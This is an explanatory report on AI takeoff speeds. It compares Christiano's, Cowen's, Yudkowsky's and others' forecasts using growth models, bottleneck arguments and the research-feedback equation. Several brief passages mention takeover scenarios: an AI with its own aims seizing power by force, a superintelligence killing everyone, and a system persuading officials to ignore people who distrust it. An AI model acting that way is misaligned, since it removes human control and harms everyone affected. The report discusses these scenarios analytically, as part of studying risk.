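# Slow versus fast AI takeoff: what economic history and financial markets say about how quickly AI will transform the economy

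## What slow and fast takeoff mean, and how they are measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the economy to transforming it. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. AI researchers have argued for more than a decade about how long takeoff will last, and economists have since joined in. Some expect gradual change, like that brought by steam, electricity and the internet, while others expect growth faster than any on record within a few years. Nobody has yet observed a takeoff, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from economic theory, the record of earlier technologies, surveys of who uses AI, productivity statistics, and the prices of bonds and shares.

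### Output, growth and productivity

Output is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. The usual measure for a single country is gross domestic product (GDP), and world output is the sum over all countries. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A country's output can rise because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour, but over long periods productivity matters far more for how rich people become.

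Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software) do not explain. Economists find its growth by subtraction. Suppose a third of national income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. In a year, capital grows by 3% and hours worked by 1%. The extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and the extra hours for about 0.7. If output grows by 2.5%, the remaining 0.8 or so of a point is growth in total factor productivity. It reflects better techniques and better organisation, along with any errors in the other figures.

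A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. People who expect gradual change often treat AI as another such technology, while those who expect rapid change point to the possibility that AI will do the inventing itself.

Growth compounds, so differences in the rate that look small on paper change the doubling time a great deal. At a growth rate of *g* a year, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

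| Growth per year | Years for output to double |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 |
| 2.5% | 28 |
| 7% | about 10 |
| 19% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1 |

The 30% row marks the usual threshold for "explosive growth" of world output.

### Two meanings of "slow"

Most AI researchers use the definition that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also expected output to double over an eight-year period before it first doubles within two years. As the table shows, output would have to grow by about 9% a year for the eight-year doubling, and then by about 19% a year for the four-year doubling.

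In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025), by contrast, uses "slow" to mean a small increase in economic growth. He expects AI to raise annual growth by only about half a percentage point, because people and institutions will absorb it slowly, though he calls the figure "very much a guess". He starts from North America's average growth of roughly 2% a year, so his forecast is about 2.5%.

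Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than the growth Cowen forecasts. It raises output by 100% over four years, while annual growth of 2.5% raises it by 10% and growth of 2% raises it by 8%. Cowen adds that most people might not notice large changes from one year to the next, but that compounding would make the world very different after a few decades. After thirty years, growth of 2.5% leaves output about 16% higher than growth of 2% does.

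Fast takeoff means that the economy is transformed within about a year or less, with no long period of rising growth beforehand. By Christiano's test, takeoff is fast if the economy doubles in one year without first having completed a doubling in four years. He pictured growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, believes takeoff will be abrupt but rejected that picture in his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expects growth to stay near its present rate until a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, kills everyone, so economic statistics would never record a year of 3,000% growth.

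An older usage classifies takeoffs only by how long they last. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be over within a decade, which puts it closer to Bostrom's moderate category. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because Christiano's distinction concerns the shape of the curve. A smooth takeoff may even finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, since AI that is useful enough to raise growth is also useful for building better AI. The proposal seems right, but the old terms are still in common use, so this report uses "Christiano's slow takeoff" or "Cowen's slow takeoff" wherever the difference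 matters.

### The speed of AI progress and the speed of economic change

Some of the confusion about takeoff comes from conflating two speeds. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which attempts to model the transition, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human ability, from "impact takeoff", how quickly their effect on the world grows.

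Davidson's main measure of takeoff in capabilities is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if it made them a priority. The measure therefore excludes further delays by firms that could adopt AI but don't.

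Davidson measures impact by the time it takes growth in world output to rise from 5% a year to 20%. The recent rate is about 3%, well below his starting point, and he excludes years in which growth is high only because the economy is recovering from a war or a disaster. He also turns Christiano's test into a sliding scale by dividing each doubling time of output by the next. If successive doublings take 24 years, 8 years, 2 years and 1 year, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. His own best guess is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, which puts his forecast between the two.

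AI capabilities can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly, or the other way round. AI might pass human ability within months, but the economy would still change slowly if regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles kept AI out of most workplaces and gave way only over several decades. Cowen takes a position of this type, and says that none of his views depends on pessimism about what AI models will be able to do. Gradual improvement can also lead to sudden economic change if more advanced systems are easier to adopt. AI might improve steadily for years with little economic effect, then reach a level at which firms can put it to work almost at once. Davidson's extreme example is a world where regulation blocks nearly all economic use of AI until an AI with aims of its own takes power by force.

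Yudkowsky shares one of Cowen's premises but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Cowen infers that growth will rise only a little, while Yudkowsky infers that it will stay on trend until some AI can get around the bureaucracy altogether. Until then, the statistics would look much the same under both forecasts.

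In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra traces much of the present disagreement to this gap. Many people who worry little about AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work a human can, within a few years, but they expect the physical world to change slowly afterwards. Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, within months or even days of becoming vastly superhuman, AI would produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the view she calls slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within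 years. She does not count research that goes only modestly faster as a takeoff, and she places the forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth, which Cowen calls a slow takeoff, at that end of the range. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) singles out the step from automated AI research to a transformed physical world as the part that needs harder thought.

### Objections to measuring takeoff by output

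Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has made the best-known case against using output to measure takeoff. He argues that the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters most. He sees faster growth as a late effect of AI progress, because before the whole world economy can speed up, firms must design new products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors, and the AI doing the work must be cheaper than the people it replaces. Seizing political or military power might take only one very capable system, however expensive to run. A less capable system might be enough if it only had to persuade those in charge to keep ignoring the people who distrust it. Governments could also hoard the best AI instead of selling its services, and output would then hardly change.

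Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonial expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and he reports that Christiano was not persuaded by it. Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Davidson grants that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

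The critique is a sound argument against treating ordinary growth as a sign that nothing dangerous is near. It is a much weaker argument against using output to measure economic change, which is what the dispute over growth is about.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* also objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because a small sector can grow very quickly for years with little effect on total output. Christiano replied with the simplest case, in which AI substitutes perfectly for people and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, since total output then rises from 2 units to 4 as AI output rises from 1 to 3. AI output was a ninth of human output two years earlier and about 1% four years earlier. Growth in AI output alone therefore nearly doubles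 total output over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow on Christiano's test.

If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output begins earlier, when AI produces only half as much as humans. With human output growing at 3% a year, total output has risen by only about two thirds over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast even though growth is still smooth. In this simple model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows by more than about threefold a year and slow if it grows by less.

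Christiano accepted much of this. In 2018 he had put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at 30%. He raised it to 40–50%, with nearly all of the probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would count as fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much value they assign to AI's work on improving AI. A test whose result can depend on an accounting choice is a weak guide to how people would experience a takeoff.

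The price index also makes takeoff harder to measure. Take a basket of goods that costs $100, half of it spent on things AI can make and half on things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and a fixed income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the income buys only twice as much. The further thousandfold drop in price adds little because most of the remaining cost is for things AI can't make cheaper. Those things are a bottleneck, an input that AI does not improve and that therefore limits the total. Similarly, in Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology are held fixed.

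### Revenue as an earlier signal

Doublings of world output can't be used to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one until the takeoff is nearly over. Christiano has therefore proposed tracking the yearly revenue of general AI systems before explosive growth begins. He expects it to reach tens of trillions of dollars by then, so that automating the rest of the economy looks like a continuation of the trend. On the fast view, revenue before takeoff is smaller. He was unsure how much smaller, so he spread his estimate from $10 million to $10 trillion.

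He then treated each milestone as evidence. If believers in fast takeoff think each of the six powers of ten is equally likely to be the last before takeoff, revenue of $1 billion, about what he guessed for 2023, rules out two of them. That eliminates a third of their probability and shifts the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Revenue of $100 billion eliminates two thirds and shifts the original odds by a factor of 3.

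A reasonable objection to this procedure was that a theory about how AGI will arrive need not imply anything about sales of earlier, quite different software. Christiano answered that a claim of fast takeoff does imply that earlier systems will not transform the world first, so some level of revenue has to count against it. That seems correct, but it doesn't establish what that level is. Machine translation alone was a plausible market of tens of billions of dollars, so believers in fast takeoff could have foreseen the first billion as easily as anyone else. If they put most of their probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, then even revenue in the tens of billions, which AI companies have since reached, barely helps distinguish the two views.

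Christiano thought costs might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because revenue also depends on whether AI companies sell their systems' work or use it themselves. Still, revenue can be observed years before output doubles. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he said the biggest question was probably how large AI revenue would be before transformative AI. He thought tens of trillions would make a slow takeoff very likely. With only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AGI.

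### What each kind of evidence could settle

Economic theory can establish which assumptions lead to explosive growth and which rule it out, but the crucial quantities have to be measured. Historical data can show whether growth has ever accelerated as sharply as Christiano's test requires and how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity, but not that AI is comparable to those technologies. Adoption surveys measure diffusion, the spread of a technology through households, firms and countries, so they are directly relevant to Cowen's forecast. They provide little evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Productivity data could confirm, after a delay, that a slow takeoff in either sense is under way, though they could never rule out an abrupt one later.

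Unlike all of these measures, interest rates and share prices depend on what investors expect, including events with no precedent. In principle, they could move even before a catastrophe like the one Yudkowsky describes, if investors saw it coming and had some reason to trade on it. But investors' expectations may be wrong.

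## Arguments that the economy will change slowly or gradually

Christiano and Cowen both predict a "slow" takeoff, but for unrelated reasons. Christiano thinks people will already be using slightly weaker AI on a large scale when someone builds extremely capable AI, so growth will pass through intermediate rates on its way to very high ones. Cowen thinks growth will hardly rise, because the parts of the economy that AI doesn't improve will limit it. The two arguments are in some tension, since the obstacles Cowen describes could stop people from using Christiano's weaker AI.

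### Christiano's argument from continuity

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that slightly less capable AI will come before extremely capable AI, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. He also argues that this earlier AI would raise growth by almost as much. He thinks the history of technology supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the gradualist side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson and revived some of Hanson's arguments.

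The profit motive supports the second premise. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much, trained a weaker AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors have a strong incentive to look for such opportunities, so Christiano expects them to pay for the intermediate stages.

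He applies the same reasoning to how quickly firms adopt AI and how well AI improves AI. Firms take a long time to adopt today's AI and would adopt very powerful AI quickly, so he expects systems in between that take an intermediate time. He also expects AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, the record of their 2021 exchange, he imagined AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. He doubts that output will jump when people stop taking part in a production process, because by then they will be contributing little to it.

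Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Human and chimpanzee brains are much alike, but chimpanzees have nothing resembling human technology. If the AI that comes just before transformative AI is like a chimpanzee, it won't be worth much. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful or for doing science, whereas AI developers will try to make every generation of their systems as useful as they can.

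### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems come first, but he denies that they must have a proportionate effect. He points out that about an hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, there was an almost critical pile of uranium that was useless as a source of power. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 further neutrons on average, but it keeps growing at 1.001. He thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

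He also interprets the chimpanzee case differently. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but much less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. He infers that a small change in design can make many new skills possible at once. Evolution produced such a change without foresight, so AI developers might find one as well. He also sees little sign in business that having most of the ideas brings a proportionate share of the success. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value.

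Yudkowsky's most important objection for economics is that Christiano's forecast requires an intermediate AI capable enough to double the world economy in four years, without anyone building a more general AI that ends the world in that time. The intermediate AI must also get past regulators. Yudkowsky notes that governments could already raise output a great deal by opening borders and allowing people to build houses, but they choose not to. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but most barriers to trade and migration have nothing to do with language.

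Christiano replied that he was predicting the combined output of people and AI after whatever delays occur in practice. But he thought an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. His argument therefore assumes both that the technology improves steadily and that people are free to use each version as it appears.

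Neither man's examples settle the matter. Amazon is a poor test, because one firm can win a market suddenly while sales in the whole industry grow smoothly. The chimpanzee comparison is better, but it is a single case, and evolution did not involve investors seeking profit. Christiano's argument from profit seems strong for products that firms can sell without anyone's permission. He gave the example of coding assistants, which he expected to improve in small steps from nearly useless to very valuable. The argument is much weaker for medicine, construction or transport, where a better product may earn nothing for years.

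### Cowen's argument from bottlenecks

Cowen argues that output depends on many inputs, and that more intelligence makes the others relatively scarcer. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he said that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else hold it back. His examples included energy, data, regulation, human stupidity and sluggish institutions.

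How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose that output *Y* comes from two equal halves of all the tasks in an economy, and that the economy produces the amount *A* of the first half and *B* of the second. The standard formula is

*Y* = [½ *A*^((ε−1)/ε) + ½ *B*^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1)).

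With ε = 0.5 the inner exponents equal −1, and output is the harmonic mean of the two halves:

*Y* = 1 / (½/*A* + ½/*B*).

If both halves start with a productivity of 1, output is also 1. If AI makes the first half 10 times as productive, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If AI makes it infinitely productive, the 0.05 falls to zero and output reaches only 2, the same limit as for the $100 basket of goods. If AI does 90% of the tasks with infinite productivity, output can rise to at most 1/0.1, or 10.

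The result changes sharply when tasks substitute more easily for one another. At an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 1, output is the geometric mean of the two halves, so a tenfold gain in one half multiplies output by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Further gains in that half keep raising output without limit.

These ceilings assume that workers whose tasks are automated do no other work. If they all moved to the other half of the tasks and did them equally well, *B* would double, and the ceiling at ε = 0.5 would rise from twofold to fourfold. A bottleneck is therefore more severe when extra workers can't fix its cause, such as a shortage of electricity or a slow approval process.

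### Cost disease

Cost disease is the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of spending. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described it in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their wages have to keep up with those in other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

The two-task example produces the same shift. At ε = 0.5, once the first half of the tasks becomes 10 times as productive, its share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. The economy's growth is the average growth of its parts, weighted by spending, so further progress in that half adds much less to overall growth.

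In a 2024 interview at the Progress Conference, Cowen applied this to the United States. He estimated that government consumption was 18% of the economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and that with non-profit organisations the total was about half. He doubted that these sectors would use AI well and thought that replacing them would take perhaps 30 years. He called the numbers guesses. The categories overlap, since public schools count as both government consumption and education, so the true share is somewhat smaller.

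Cowen's interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, objected that cost disease arises because workers are scarce. A barber's wage rises because the barber could work in a more productive industry, and that pressure disappears if AI can supply every barbershop with a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that barbers and quartets only illustrate the general problem, which is that some input will always be scarce. Patel is right about the original mechanism if machines can do a barber's work. Cowen's broader argument still holds, but it depends on identifying an input that will stay scarce.

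Cost disease by itself also allows a large boom. Suppose the half of the economy that uses AI grows by 40% a year and the other half by 2%, with an elasticity of substitution between them of ε = 0.5. Total output grows by about 18% in the first year, 7% in the sixth and 3% in the eleventh. After ten years it is 2.3 times its starting level, compared with 1.2 times if the whole economy had grown by 2% a year.

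Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make this point against the bottleneck argument in general in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They argue that even if regulation or a preference for human-made goods kept large parts of the economy from being automated, the temporary gains elsewhere could be massive. They think that if AI automates nearly everything, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. Cowen can reach a figure as low as half a percentage point only by also claiming that the productive half won't grow by anything like 40%, and cost disease gives no reason to believe that.

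### Regulators and reluctant users

Cowen thinks people will slow the change. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines will depend on how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. He told Patel that a drug that would have taken 20 years might take 10, but it would still have to go through the same system of clinical trials and regulation at the end.

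He expects many obstacles besides regulation. Some employees will dislike AI and some managers will adopt it late, and he cites university faculty senates as an example of such resistance. He also expects opposition to grow once AI starts to change how the world looks, because people will have raised their children for a different kind of life. He argues that intelligence can achieve little alone, noting that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply of clean water although engineers have long known how to provide one.

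In his best-known reply, Patel imagined a farmer in 2000 BC who was told that growth would one day rise 10-fold or 100-fold, to 2% a year, and who answered by listing bottlenecks. Patel asked what one should say to the farmer, knowing what happened. Cowen said he and the farmer would agree that it was going to take a long time. Patel then asked whether the example at least showed that growth can accelerate without bottlenecks cancelling the gain, and Cowen turned to the calm state of financial markets.

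The farmer's case shows that a list of bottlenecks can't rule out faster growth, because every past economy had bottlenecks too. Cowen is also right that the farmer's descendants waited nearly four thousand years for it. The exchange therefore doesn't settle the disputed question of how long the present obstacles will last.

Patel also cited China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen replied that China started from an income of around $200 a person. A poor country can copy methods that richer ones already use, which the richest countries can't do. But China's example suggests that a government can remove political and institutional obstacles quickly when it wants to.

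### The O-ring model and the value of intelligence

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a product requires many steps, and a mistake in any one of them can ruin it. If a product has ten steps and each is done correctly 90% of the time, all ten go right only 35% of the time. If AI performs nine steps perfectly and a person performs the tenth as before, the success rate rises to 90%, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it.

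Cowen uses a stricter form, in which the worst performer sets the level for everyone. A basketball team with one weak defender will keep giving up points because of him, however good the other four are. Cowen expects humans to soon be the worst performers in the kinds of work where AI is meant to do best, so that much of each new model's extra ability will be wasted when it works with people.

He allows an exception for calculations in which the machine doesn't need to work with people. That exception could become very large. A firm whose one human step holds back the other nine has a strong reason to automate it, and the better the AI is at the nine, the more the firm gains from doing so. In the O-ring model, then, partial automation can disappoint, but the last human step is also the most valuable one to automate. Christiano expects that people will be adding little by the time they leave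 a process, which assumes that they don't become a bottleneck in this way.

Cowen's final argument is that adding intelligence to the economy won't raise productivity dramatically, because people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. Patel cited an estimate by Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-writer on the blog Marginal Revolution. If one worker in a thousand is a genius, the American labour force of 164 million contains 164,000 of them, and AI might supply a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that the most successful people combine eight or nine strengths, and that the combination is what's scarce. When Patel said that AI could have the other traits too, Cowen agreed that it would be conscientious as well as smart, but he kept to his forecast of half a percentage point.

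The wage evidence seems the weakest part of his case. It compares individuals within the human range of ability, in an economy where the number of able people is roughly fixed, which is different from adding millions of new workers. Wages also leave out most of the value of inventions, which goes to people other than the inventor.

Cowen goes further and doubts that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the rate of economic growth. This view conflicts with models of research feedback, in which more researchers produce more ideas. Yet he agrees that a world with a tenth as many people could not have an economy of today's size. He calls the asymmetry odd and offers little explanation beyond remarking that shrinking organisations often collapse.

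### The weak-links paper

*Past Automation and Future A.I*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), is the most detailed attempt to quantify bottlenecks. In their model, an economy consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. ε is 0.3, so the scarcest tasks limit output even more than in the example with ε = 0.5.

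They support that choice with estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Most of these lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model such estimates are an upper bound on ε. They also note that the share of income in American private business going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. When something becomes vastly more abundant and people spend a smaller share of income on it, ε is probably below 1. The decline can't show how far below, though, and the ceilings depend heavily on that.

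Jones and Tonetti then calculate how much GDP would rise if part of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2% if ε were 0.5 and by less than 1% at their value of 0.3. They attribute about a third of GDP to cognitive work that a person could do remotely with a computer. If AI did all of this work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by slightly less than a fifth.

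To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate what fraction machines performed in various years. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The authors call the measurement "heroic". From these figures and official data, they calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

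The historical result is sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which new ideas improve both machines and people, and machines take over part of the work of producing ideas. In one run, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend (19% in an early draft). In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, more than double the actual rate, then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential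 tasks.

Even the second run is slow by Christiano's test. The paper explains this run with a simplified equation in which each doubling of income takes slightly less than half as long as the one before. Output therefore doubles over four years well before it first doubles in one year. In this model, an economy with strong bottlenecks could still go through Christiano's slow takeoff, but decades later than many AI researchers expect.

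The authors also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is above zero, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the authors assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the first run, however, changing the share makes no visible difference for 75 years.

Cowen publicised Jones and Tonetti's early draft in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), his most recent statement on the subject. He highlighted the sentence in which they attribute the gain from automation to moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. He agrees with them only partly, because he said in his 2025 essay that the standard growth models can't give reliable answers about AI. He compares AI to a piece of *Star Trek* technology that has fallen into the backyard, and asks how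 long people will take to fit it in with everything else they do.

Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains must wait until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that link automated work together. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links delay AI's benefits and might bring forward its risks. An attacker who uses AI to damage a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm even if growth has hardly changed.

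*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement over growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. The speed of automation matters at least as much. In the first run, machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate at which automating half of them would take about 40 years. In the second run, the initial rate is 4%, and automating half would take about 17 years. Automating half within a decade would require a rate of about 7%, faster than either run at its start.

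Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects on these grounds. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, whereas the fastest scenario in the version he discusses reaches 13%. He attributes the gap to automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Past machines were mostly built for particular tasks, so a general AI may well spread from task to task faster than history suggests. But a forecast of 30% growth needs evidence that AI will spread this quickly in physical work and regulated industries as well as in software.

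### What half a percentage point requires

Cowen's forecast implies 16% of extra output after 30 years, which the economy would gain in a little over seven years of ordinary 2% growth. People in 2055 would then have roughly the incomes they would otherwise have had in 2062. Cowen told Patel that the extra growth would make an "enormous difference" over 30 or 40 years and would transform the entire world. That claim is hard to reconcile with a gain of this size, unless most of the benefit comes in forms that GDP doesn't count.

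One criticism of Cowen's forecast is that it makes sense only if AI remains a useful but fairly weak tool that never approaches AGI. Cowen denies believing that it will. In the 2024 interview he said he would not be shocked if AI regularly beat human experts on hard economics questions within three years. If he believes in strong AI, his forecast must depend almost entirely on the obstacles.

The formula behind the two-task example shows how strong they would have to be. If AI becomes infinitely productive at a share *s* of the economy and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))^(ε/(1−ε)).

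| Share of the economy automated | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

If, over 30 years, AI transformed the half of the economy that Cowen thinks can use it and did nothing for the rest, then at ε = 0.5 output would double relative to its trend and growth would average about 4.4% a year. At ε = 0.3, growth would average about 3%. For growth to be as low as 2.5%, ε would have to be about 0.17, which is below nearly all the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite. If the workers AI replaced could also move to the other half and do equally well there, output would at least double however low ε was.

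Bottlenecks between tasks can therefore prevent explosive growth for a long time, but they don't easily make AI's effect on growth as small as Cowen estimates. For the effect to be that small, even the sectors open to AI would have to adopt it slowly and incompletely. Cowen predicts that they will, citing the decades that electrification took and the steadiness of American growth at about 2%.

The more general bottleneck argument holds only if ε is well below 1 and the tasks left to people make up a substantial part of the economy. Those tasks must also be hard to expand, or the people AI replaces will do more of them, and customers must be unable to avoid them by buying something else. A patient can't choose a drug that skips its clinical trials, but a company can replace a slow supplier, and a country whose rules keep AI out may lose business to one that allows it. The argument is therefore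 strongest for care, construction and regulated medicine over the next decade or two, and weakest for work that firms can do entirely on computers.

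## Models in which AI makes growth accelerate sharply

In the bottleneck models, growth slows because some input, usually human labour, stays scarce. Growth becomes explosive in models where the economy can produce more of that input. AI and robots might replace workers, so that the effective workforce grows with investment instead of population. AI might also do research, so that better technology adds researchers, who improve the technology further.

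### Replacing labour with machines

Investment alone can't keep growth high in an ordinary economy, because extra equipment adds less and less when the number of workers stays the same. A second computer for each employee, for example, adds less than the first did. If machines can do all the work, though, investment can expand the workforce as well as the equipment. Doubling the machines, buildings and tools then doubles output, and further investment stays as profitable as before.

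Suppose a machine that can replace one worker costs $150,000, including its premises and equipment, and produces $75,000 of output a year. If owners reinvest 30% of output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 5% a year (0.3 × 75,000/150,000 − 0.1). If each machine costs $50,000 instead, the number grows by 35% a year, and output grows with it. Growth would then be explosive without any further inventions, but only if the machines are cheap and can do everything, including building more machines.

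The economists Trammell and Korinek review such models and find that fully automating production dramatically raises growth under a wide range of assumptions, and that workers' share of income falls. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

Erdil and Besiroglu combine the two routes in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. In standard models of research and growth, an economy with twice the people and twice the capital produces twice as much with its existing ideas. It also has more researchers, who find more ideas, so output more than doubles. This feedback is weak today because richer countries don't have more children, though it may have driven the slow acceleration of growth in the distant past. If owners of AI could turn output into more AI workers, the feedback would return and work much faster than it did when it depended on raising children.

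### The research equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation of this form, leaving out a constant:

Δ*A* = *A*^φ × *R*^λ

*A* is the level of technology, Δ*A* is its increase over a year, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces about 1.7 times as many discoveries, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. It is positive if earlier inventions make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have used up the easy ideas.

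Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

Δ*A*/*A* = *A*^(φ−1) × *R*^λ

If φ is below 1, the first factor shrinks as technology improves, so steady growth requires ever more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

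Δ*A*/*A* = *A*^(φ+λ−1)

Growth therefore speeds up if φ + λ exceeds 1, stays constant if the sum is exactly 1, and fades if it is less.

If φ and λ are both 0.75, they add up to 1.5, and each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 8.5 months and the third takes 6 months. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years. Economists call this a singularity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the result means only that growth keeps accelerating until some assumption fails.

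If φ is −0.25 instead, the sum is 0.5 and each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes about 23 years. AI still does all the research, but progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

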